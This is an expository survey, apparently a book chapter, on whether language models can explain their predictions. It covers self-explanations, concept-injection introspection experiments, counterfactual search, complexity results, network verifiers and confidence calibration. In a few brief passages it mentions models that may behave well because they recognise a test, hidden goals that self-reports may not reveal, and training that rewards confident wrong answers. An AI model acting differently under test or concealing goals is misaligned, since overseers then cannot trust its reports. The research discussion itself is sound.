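*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied harder cases. The researchers' software searched real conversations for surprising answers, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short piece of code that called randomNum(10, 2). It usually gave the range of results as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. The code named the two inputs "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only one of 30 when the software renamed them "a" and "b". A faithful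 explanation of Gemma's answer would have mentioned the misleading names.

Karvonen and colleagues then showed a second model such conversations and asked it whether a particular edit would change the answer. Three tools that read the first model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the second model's predictions. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, used short lists of features, any of which could plausibly matter. The gains they measured for self-explanations may therefore not extend to surprising answers, which people have more reason to ask about.

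Most readers in these tests were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested people, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation along with the answer can make the answer worse, and that both the answer and the explanation can vary when a user repeats the same prompt. An explanation from one run may therefore not apply to the next. Models can also describe what would have changed their answer, or state how confident they are, but those claims need separate tests.

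### Reports on internal states

To test whether a model can report on its internal state, researchers need to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solved this problem by creating the state artificially. The experiment, first published in 2025, is called concept injection.

Lindsey obtained a pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording a model's activity in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. He added the pattern to one of the model's layers while it answered. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the word, and then named the right word or a closely related one. The model therefore couldn't find the word by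 reading its own answer.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, neither it nor any other released Claude model falsely reported one. This is strong evidence that the injections caused the reports, although the result would also be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injected patterns also didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. But some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests, often gave false alarms.

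The model's denials were much less informative. If researchers inject a thought in half of all trials and a model detects 20% of the injected thoughts without false alarms, there is still a 44% chance that they injected one when the model reports nothing. In one trial, researchers injected the pattern for "ocean" and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

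Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report on its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, the state must cause it, and this influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also internally represent the fact that it is in this state, and not just turn the state directly into words. For example, an injected pattern for "love" might simply make the word "love" more likely after "I am thinking about". Asking the model whether there is an injected thought makes this explanation less likely, but Lindsey did not directly demonstrate the internal representation.

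Other studies, including *Latent Introspection* (2026), have repeated the main result on open-weight models. Much of the debate is now about what the models detect. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that even accurate detection is only a response to something irregular, without recognition of what it is. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) supports that view, reporting that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a manipulation of their input. However, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found signs that models process information about their internal state and regulate its expression before they answer.

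The experiments provide little evidence about whether models can explain ordinary answers. An injected concept is unrelated to the prompt, whereas the reason for a loan decision is usually one of many relevant details in it. A model could detect every injection and still be unable to tell which record decided a loan application. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent the details it adds to a correct report, such as how the thought "feels".

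### Training for accurate self-description

Models can learn to report internal states that they otherwise don't mention. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected patterns for pain, sadness and fear into Llama and Qwen models. Without special training, the models never named the injected state, although a simple classifier could identify it from their internal activity. After training, they reported the correct condition for all 40 tasks kept out of training, even when the question had new wording. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that the state is absent.

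The ability to describe a decision can also develop separately from the ability to make it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that faithful self-reports lagged far behind good decisions during training and then appeared quite suddenly.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represent, how parts of their internal activity affect one another, and which words in a prompt influenced an output. Existing interpretability methods supplied the correct answers for training. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of these kinds. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. But if an interpretability method gives a wrong answer, the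 model learns to repeat it.

Another approach is to reward explanations that help a reader predict the model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for chains of thought. They planted a cue in each prompt and rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict what the first would answer without the cue. The reasoning had to mention the cue if the cue had changed the answer, and not attribute the answer to it otherwise. Readers' scores, which combined success in both cases, rose by about 35 points. For more general changes to the question, their predictions became only 2 points more accurate. The improvement also didn't extend to cues that argued against an answer rather than for one.

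This training makes a model's reasoning more likely to mention the cue's influence, but it doesn't remove that influence. The model may defer to a supposed professor as much as before. Such a mention helps someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer, and a lender could use the information to correct the model.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models also improved on new kinds of conversation and on questions with planted hints, which were not in the training. Training them to write open-ended explanations was less successful. Those explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

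They also tested whether the models used private information about themselves. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about their own behaviour and on the same kind of data about the other model. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that either used private information. Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-explanation, but on different tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. It also cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably had not caused them.

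It makes little difference to a loan applicant whether an accurate explanation comes from special access or from learned habits. The source matters more to an auditor looking for a hidden goal, because if the model has only the information an outsider could get from its behaviour, its report cannot reveal a goal that has not yet affected that behaviour.

Training a model to report accurately on itself can establish a measured success rate on questions like those in the tests, but it can't guarantee the same rate on other kinds of question, as the results for cues against an answer show. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also warns that such training may create a mechanism for one task without revealing any general ability. Rewarding explanations that help readers predict behaviour doesn't ensure that they describe the computation correctly either. The two versions of the lender's check behave identically,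 so an explanation that describes the wrong one would earn the same reward.

Training and testing both need cases where someone already knows the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in their cases anyone can find the answer by editing the prompt and running the model again. Editing the prompt cannot settle whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. A trained report could suggest that possibility to an auditor, but the success rate of such reports on easier questions would not show how far to trust this one.

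## Finding and proving what would change a prediction

Running a model on an edited input shows whether that edit changes the output. But an applicant who asks what would have changed a lender's decision usually has no particular edit in mind, so someone has to search for one. If she also asks whether anything else would have changed it, an ordinary search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing would have.

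### Searching for the nearest change

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. The applicant can use this information without knowing how the model works.

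Their search turns training around. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters, whereas the search holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input. For an input *x* and a desired output *y*′, it looks for the input *x*′ that minimises

λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term is a penalty, weighted by λ, for missing the desired output *y*′, and *d* is the distance between the original input and the new one. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to *y*′.

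For the applicant in the lender's check, *x* is (1, 1) and the output is 0. Suppose that the desired output is 1 and that *d* counts the records changed:

| Candidate | Output | Distance | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 12 |

Changing nothing has the lowest total when λ = 0.5, but when λ = 10, removing the loan from the form and removing it from the register tie for the lowest. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points, which can find different answers, and they suggest giving people more than one. Attribution scores can't replace this search because they don't show how the output responds to a change.

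### What counts as near

The answer also depends on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, which the data records as 0 for white and 1 for black. Models trained on this data tend to be biased against black students. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, and the network predicted a below-average result. The search looked for what would have led to an average prediction:

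| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Squared differences, race must be 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| The same, adjusted for how much each feature varies | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for how much each feature varies | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

All four rows describe the same network and student. The first gives her a race that doesn't exist, and the second gives her a grade average outside the expected range. For another student, the second measure produced a negative grade average. Wachter and colleagues recommend the last measure as a starting point because it tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the answers shorter.

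The student's race changes in every row, which is evidence that the network's prediction for her depended on it. But an answer that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the prediction.

If the software can use fractions, the lender's check also gives impossible values. With λ = 10, the lowest total is at (0.05, 1), which means a twentieth of a loan on the form, or at the equivalent point for the register.

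### Changes that nobody can see

Image models have a more serious problem because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a search for the nearest change is also a search for an adversarial perturbation. This is a change to an image, often too slight for people to notice, that makes the model classify it differently.

One reason such changes exist is that images have so many inputs. Suppose that a linear model reads an image as 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and that each value has a parameter of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value from 0 to 1 alters the output by only 0.01. But suppose someone changes every value by 1/255, a single step of brightness, in whichever direction raises the output. The output then rises by

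150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

This happens even without interactions. "The model would have given a different answer if 150,528 pixel values had each been slightly different" is true of the model but not useful to a person. Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the altered images lie just outside the range of real images, and concluded that counterfactuals could not reliably explain image models until researchers could better describe what real images are like.

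### Equally accurate models with different answers

Two models can be equally accurate and still differ about what would change a prediction. Suppose that the lender replaces its check with a model trained on past applications, and that none of those applications had a loan in the register but not on the form:

| *A* (form) | *B* (register) | Past applications | Original check | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
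| 0 | 0 | some | not flagged | not flagged |
| 1 | 0 | some | flagged | flagged |
| 1 | 1 | some | not flagged | not flagged |
| 0 | 1 | none | flagged | not flagged |

The new model has learned to flag an application only if the form lists a loan that the register doesn't. It gives the same result as the original check on every past application, so testing on those applications could not distinguish the two. For the applicant with *A* = *B* = 1, changing the form would reverse the original check's result but not the new model's. Changing the register would reverse both.

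Questions about what would change a prediction often involve inputs that have never occurred, which accuracy tests don't cover. With more features, more combinations are missing from the data, so there are more inputs on which models' predictions can differ. These gaps may also explain why the electrocardiogram networks described earlier had different attribution maps.

### Realistic answers and what they cost

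Researchers can restrict the search to avoid useless answers. But each restriction removes candidates, so the nearest remaining answer may be further away, or there may be none left.

A plausible answer is an input that could occur. To rule out impossible values for race, Wachter and colleagues ran the search twice, once with each permitted value, and kept the nearer result. In another experiment, on diabetes risk, they kept every feature within the range found in the training data. Running a separate search for each combination of values is practical for a few features, but ten yes/no features would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 searches. Neither method guarantees that the values are realistic in combination.

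An actionable answer suggests only changes the person can make. Researchers call such advice recourse if it tells the person how to get a different decision. A search that treats features as independent can suggest a new career with the same income, although changing careers usually changes income too. Avoiding this requires a causal model, which describes how changing one feature affects the others. Wachter and colleagues considered an accurate causal model extremely challenging to build, even for features such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies.

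Another option is to let users choose which features an explanation may change, as in the system Sokol and Flach (2020) describe in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*. The developer then doesn't have to guess what each user can change. However, someone who can request many such explanations may learn enough to copy the model or game it. Sokol and Flach's system uses a decision tree, which makes counterfactuals easier to find because software can compare the branches.

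A robust answer still works after small changes to the model or the input. In the table above, changing the register still works after the lender switches models but changing the form doesn't, so requiring a robust answer leaves the applicant with fewer options. It can also raise the income she needs. Suppose the current model approves loans from an income of £45,000, but equally accurate versions have thresholds of up to £48,000. To meet the threshold in all of them, she would have to earn £3,000 more than the current model requires. The lender also has to find out how much the versions differ, and training a large language model many times to do this would be far too expensive.

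### Rewording a prompt

The formula for the nearest change works best when inputs are numbers that can change gradually. Words can't, so software usually replaces one word with another, for example "terrible" with "great" in a film review, and runs the model after each replacement. With 100,000 possible words for each position, a 1,000-word text allows about 100 million ways to replace one word and 5 quadrillion ways to replace two.

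Some of these replacements don't change any facts. For example, neutral names nearly always prevented Gemma-3-27B's mistake about a short piece of code. A rewording like this resembles an imperceptible change to an image. It correctly shows what the output depended on, but a loan applicant couldn't act on it, and she would have good reason to complain if such a difference in wording had decided her case.

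*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wording on a simple task. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, had to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The test used 50 versions of the question and covered all 1,920 combinations of age and education. The model's predictions were stable across wordings except in a narrow band of cases near the point where it switched from one answer to the other.

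For people in that band, changing the wording can change the prediction. A single run can't show whether a new answer came from a change in the facts or from the model's instability. For everyone else in this test, the facts determined the answer. This is encouraging, but a test of one model on a question with two facts provides little evidence about long prompts, where the same facts can be worded in many more ways.

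### Asking a model for the smallest change

Mayne and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether language models can say what would change their own predictions. They used three tasks: the income task, predicting whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and predicting whether a patient had heart disease. Each had two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. They ran every model on every input, so they knew exactly where its answer switched and the smallest change needed to switch it.

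After each prediction, they asked the model to edit the input so that it would have predicted the opposite. They then gave it the edited input in a new conversation, where it couldn't see its earlier answer. In one version they asked for any edit that would work, and in another they asked for the smallest. They tested seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The excess distance in the table is how much further a successful edit went than necessary, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset.

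| Result | Any edit | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the prediction (income task, average of all models) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Edits that changed the prediction (o3) | 100% | about 40% |
| Excess distance for o3 (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Edits that were exactly the smallest possible (all models and tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When any edit that changed the prediction was acceptable, the models tended to make huge ones. Asked to change a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. This answer is correct but reveals almost nothing about where the model's threshold lies. When the models had to make the smallest such edit, they usually changed too little to alter the prediction, so their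 explanations were false. No model found the smallest edit in more than 32% of cases on any task.

Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that the models failed because they didn't try to predict their own answers. In 30 chains of thought, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly considered what its own answer would be, and it often wrote as if the question were about some other model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Unstable predictions could not explain most of the failures, because 91.4% of the failed edits they checked for Llama failed under all 50 wordings of the question. Poor arithmetic could not explain the results for the best models either, since o3 always identified which of four inputs was nearest to a given one in 1,000 trials.

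These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But tasks this small don't require asking the model, because running it on every input gives the exact answer. On larger tasks, the model can suggest a candidate, which takes one more run to test.

### What holds a prediction in place

A successful counterfactual shows one way to change a prediction, but not which features keep it as it is. A set of features that guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the others take, is called a sufficient reason. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else about it. The counterpart of a sufficient reason is the minimum change required, the smallest number of features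 that would have to change to alter the prediction.

The two are closely connected. If length and font size are sufficient for the rejection, every change that gets the paper accepted must alter at least one of them. Deleting two formulas would therefore not be enough unless it shortened the paper to 10 pages.

In the lender's check, neither *A* = 1 nor *B* = 1 is a sufficient reason for the applicant's result, because changing the other record would get her application flagged. Only the two together are sufficient, while the minimum change is a single record. For the check that flags an odd number of yeses among 1,000 records, the minimum change is still one record, but the only sufficient reason consists of all 1,000.

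A person may not need a complete guarantee, so Barceló and colleagues also consider how many ways of filling in the remaining features lead to a given output. For example, if *A* = 1 and *B* is unknown, the check flags one of the two possible applications.

### How hard the questions are

Barceló and colleagues worked out how quickly the computing time for these questions can grow with the model's size. They considered models with yes/no features and a yes/no output. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

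| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features alter the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other features give a yes? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

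For an NP-complete problem, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, because it would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which researchers have failed to find fast methods for decades. Finding the minimum change that alters a neural network's prediction is such a problem. One run of the network shows whether a proposed change works, but finding that change may require trying a huge number of combinations.

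For a coNP-complete problem, anyone can check a refutation quickly. For example, a single counterexample proves that a set of features is not a sufficient reason for a prediction, but confirming that the set is sufficient requires ruling out every possible counterexample.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network belongs to the harder class, Σ₂ᵖ, because it requires searching through sets of features, and even checking one set is coNP-complete. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard for a machine that could solve every NP-complete problem instantly. #P-complete problems, which involve counting all the solutions instead of finding one, are probably harder still.

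The first three questions are easy for linear models because each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are. Suppose a lender gives 3 points for a steady job, 2 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and approves any applicant with at least 4. An applicant with all three has 6 points. Without the job she would have 3 and be rejected, so the minimum change is one feature. The job alone guarantees only 3 points, but the job and savings together guarantee 5, so they are a smallest sufficient reason. Sorting the features by points is enough to answer both questions.

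Even for decision trees, finding the smallest sufficient reason for a result is NP-complete. The conditions along a branch are always a sufficient reason, but some may be unnecessary. For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues showed, under a further assumption about complexity classes, that the minimum-change question is harder with 36 layers than with 6, provided that the parameters don't have too many digits. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to models that combine several others, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends it to models that add up separate contributions.

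### What worst-case results leave open

These results, like the hardness results for finding circuits, concern the worst case, so trained networks may be easier to analyze. The proofs rely on networks that encode difficult logic or graph problems. Barceló and colleagues call the focus on the worst case a limitation. The results also describe how the difficulty grows with problem size, so small cases aren't necessarily difficult. With 20 yes/no features, a computer can try all 1,048,576 inputs.

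Approximate answers can be easy, too. A random sample of 10,000 ways of filling in the missing features will usually give the share that get a yes to within one percentage point. This is often enough for someone who wants to know whether a reason nearly always holds, but it can't rule out rare exceptions, which might include the applicant's own case. Estimating the number of yes answers to within a small percentage of its true value is harder. Barceló and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can do this for neural networks.

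None of this shows that trained networks are easy. To find out, researchers have to try to prove things about them.

### Proofs about trained networks

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a range of inputs, and tries either to prove a claim about every input in the range or to find a counterexample. The small network that computes the lender's check can show how one works:

*f* = max(0, *A* + *B*) − 2 max(0, *A* + *B* − 1)

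Suppose scanning software now gives each record a value between 0 and 1, and the lender flags an application if *f* is above 0.5. The claim is that no pair of values between 0.85 and 1 leads to a flag.

1. The verifier calculates limits for each unit. *A* + *B* is between 1.7 and 2, so the first unit is between 1.7 and 2 and the second between 0.7 and 1.
2. It combines them. The output can't be higher than 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. This is above 0.5, so the claim is still unproven. The limit is too high because it combines the first unit's highest value with the second's lowest, and these can't occur together.
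3. It splits the problem. Dividing each record's range at 0.925 gives four smaller regions. Repeating the calculation for each gives upper limits of 0.45 or less, which proves the claim.

The leading tools use tighter limits than these, and split the problem into regions when the limits still aren't tight enough. Each split can double the number of regions, so a difficult network can take longer than any time limit allows.

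*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. In a separate test, the same tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems about six image classifiers. It ran out of time on only 5% of the problems overall, and on 14% of those for the classifier with the most timeouts.

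So verification is often feasible for trained networks, despite the worst-case results. However, the developers had trained those six classifiers to be provably robust, and the problems only covered changes of at most 8/255 in each pixel value. Verifying a sufficient reason means covering much larger changes, because the features outside it can take any value.

### From verifiers to language models

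The networks in the competition were tiny compared with current language models:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
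| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | The class stays the same for a range of numerical inputs that includes paraphrases |

Mistral Large 4 has about 7,600 times as many parameters as the largest of these. It has about 14 million times as many as the transformers, which are a more relevant comparison because language models use the same kind of attention layers. The transformers' designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow because the design is difficult to verify. For larger transformers, Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen that aims to verify large GPT models.

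The work on sentence classifiers comes closest to proving whether rewording a sentence would change its classification. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies those numbers. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases, converted them into numbers and drew a box around the results. A verifier can prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, which might place another paraphrase outside the box.

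A verifier can also produce explanations. The software starts with every feature fixed, frees one at a time and uses the verifier to check whether the prediction could now change. If it could, the software fixes that feature again. Otherwise, the feature stays free. In the lender's check, freeing either record allows a flag, so both stay fixed. In general, the features left fixed form a sufficient reason, and removing any one of them would make it insufficient. A different sufficient reason may still have fewer features.

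This takes one proof per feature. For VGG-16, the competition allowed an average of 20 minutes per problem, and at that rate 150,528 values would take nearly six years. Grouping pixels into patches would reduce the number of proofs, but each would still have to cover everything the free patches could contain. Such an explainer can't handle larger networks than its verifier can. Researchers are looking for shortcuts. *Additive Models Explained* cites a 2025 method by Bassan and colleagues that uses abstraction, which replaces a network with a simplified version that is easier to reason about.

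A proof is only as reliable as the software that produced it. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers when they run it, so the verifier's result can differ from the network's when an output is very close to a threshold. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but readers must trust a claim that none exists unless the tool also supplies a proof that other software can check. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

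### Testing one change or describing them all

Testing one given change takes a single run of the model, whatever its size, or several runs if the output involves chance. It doesn't require access to the parameters. Finding a change that works can take thousands of runs, but checking it afterwards takes only one or a few. Describing all the conditions under which a prediction would change is harder, because the description has to be right about every input, including those that nobody has tried. Doing this for a trillion-parameter model that reads free text is far beyond what the verifiers in the competition can do.

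A lender can still get a complete answer to a narrower question. Suppose it fixes the wording of the prompt, makes the model's output repeatable and lets only five fields vary, each with ten possible values. Running the model on all 100,000 possible inputs would take about 28 hours at one second each. The lender would then know every change to those five fields that would reverse the decision on the applicant, and which is the smallest, but not the effect of any other change, such as adding a sentence to the applicant's letter.

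## Measuring how confident to be

A lender can count how often its model is right even when it can't list every change that would reverse the model's decisions. It can therefore use past outcomes to answer part of the third question, even if nobody can explain the model.

The model's confidence is a number it produces. The user's confidence should also depend on how often past predictions with that number came true, whether the present case resembles those earlier ones, and whatever else the user knows. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying, but only 75 of the last 100 applicants with that figure repaid. A loan officer who knows nothing more should be 75% confident that he will repay, and less confident if she knows he has just lost his job.

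A single number also can't show where the uncertainty comes from. A clerk who has seen an applicant's form but not the credit register might give a 50% chance that the lender's check will flag the application. If faulty software flagged half of all applications at random, a clerk who had seen both records would give the same figure. The first clerk can remove the uncertainty by looking at the register, but the second can't. Researchers call uncertainty from ignorance epistemic and uncertainty from chance aleatoric. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper, attributes language models' overconfidence partly to their inability to estimate these two kinds of uncertainty and partly to training that rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

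### Calibration and its average error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a weather forecaster, following the statistician A. P. Dawid. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other probability the forecaster uses. This is stricter than requiring the average forecast to match the overall share of rainy days.

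The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |share right − average confidence|

where *n* is the number of predictions in a group and *N* is the total. For 200 predictions at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
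|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The expected calibration error is 0.075, although neither group has a gap of that size. Some studies instead square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. This root-mean-square (RMS) error is about 0.106 here.

Confidence figures can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Suppose a model has to predict the result of the lender's check from the form alone, and all four combinations of records are equally common. If it gives every application a 50% chance of a flag, its calibration error is zero, because half of the applications do get one. But the figure is the same for every applicant, so it doesn't distinguish the applications that will be flagged from those that won't.

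Good calibration overall can also hide large errors for particular groups. Suppose a model gives each of 100 loan applicants a 90% chance of repaying. All 80 employees repay, but only 10 of the 20 self-employed applicants do. The 90% figure matches the overall repayment rate, but it is too low for the employees and far too high for the self-employed. Checking smaller groups gives more relevant figures, but each is based on fewer cases, and the group that matches an applicant in every respect may contain only that applicant.

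### Three signals from a language model

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence using the probabilities it assigns to words, a confidence figure in its answer, or how well its answers agree across repeats of the same question.

A language model's word probabilities are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. This means they roughly match how often each word turns out to be right. If raising all the larger probabilities and lowering the rest would improve the model's predictions, training tends to make that change. Kalai and colleagues reprint results that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities for options A to D were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

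For free text, the probabilities are harder to use because a model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Austin" and "It's Austin". Developers of closed models may not reveal the probabilities. In that case, a user can calculate probabilities with a separate open-weight model, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text.

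Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage is simpler and works with any chatbot. However, the model generates the percentage as text, and it may not match the word probabilities or how often the model's answers are correct.

Semantic entropy measures agreement in meaning among repeated answers. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1. Ask the model the same question *K* times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
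2. Use a second language model to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Divide the size of each group by *K* to get its share, *p*.
4. Calculate *H* = −Σ *p* log *p* over the groups.

If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, *H* is about 0.80, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed.

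Two tests by Kalai and colleagues show what semantic entropy can and can't detect. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Semantic entropy is as high as it can be for three answers, which is a correct warning to the user. They also asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model always answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. Because these wrong answers form at most two groups, *H* can't exceed 0.69. Repeating a question exposes made-up answers that change each time, but a model that always makes the same mistake will look certain.

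A long answer may contain one false sentence among many true ones, so confidence needs to be measured separately for each claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt and records whether each answer supports it, contradicts it or does neither. Generating so many answers takes a lot of computation, which *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) names as the main drawback of an otherwise very competitive method.

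### Measurements on recent models

Models' stated confidence has been very unreliable on hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. It asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and found high RMS calibration errors for every model tested. A model that always stated 90% confidence but was right 40% of the time would have an error of 50%.

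Some of the models' error may come from mistakes in the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with high confidence counts as confidently wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 others and left 689 as uncertain. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions. The eight leading models that Zhai and colleagues tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark. If an overconfident model's stated confidence stays the same, that gain reduces the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by the same amount.

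Calibration error also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. A model that gets every answer wrong and assigns each one 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

Results on more ordinary tasks are mixed. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), two leading language models read police reports of road crashes and gave probabilities for facts about the crashes. The researchers compared these probabilities with human labels on 2,465 items. One model had a calibration error of only 0.0027. The other model's error was more than eight times as large, and that model overstated how common the facts were. Good calibration in one model is therefore poor evidence that another is well calibrated, even on the same task. *GRACE* (2025) used questions that reveal one clue at a time and found that the best human teams were more accurate and better calibrated than the models it tested.

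Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) got better results using agreement between answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave four models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, then added a consistency check. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about a percentage point.

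| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For the first three models, a single repetition removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, along with some right ones. The check was less effective for Claude Opus 4.5, presumably because its remaining errors were more consistent.

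In another version, the instructions said that declining to answer would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, so the models should have answered only if they were more than 75% likely to be right. Without the consistency check, all four would have scored higher by declining every question, which means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers they gave were right. They were also overconfident when the threshold was 90%. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

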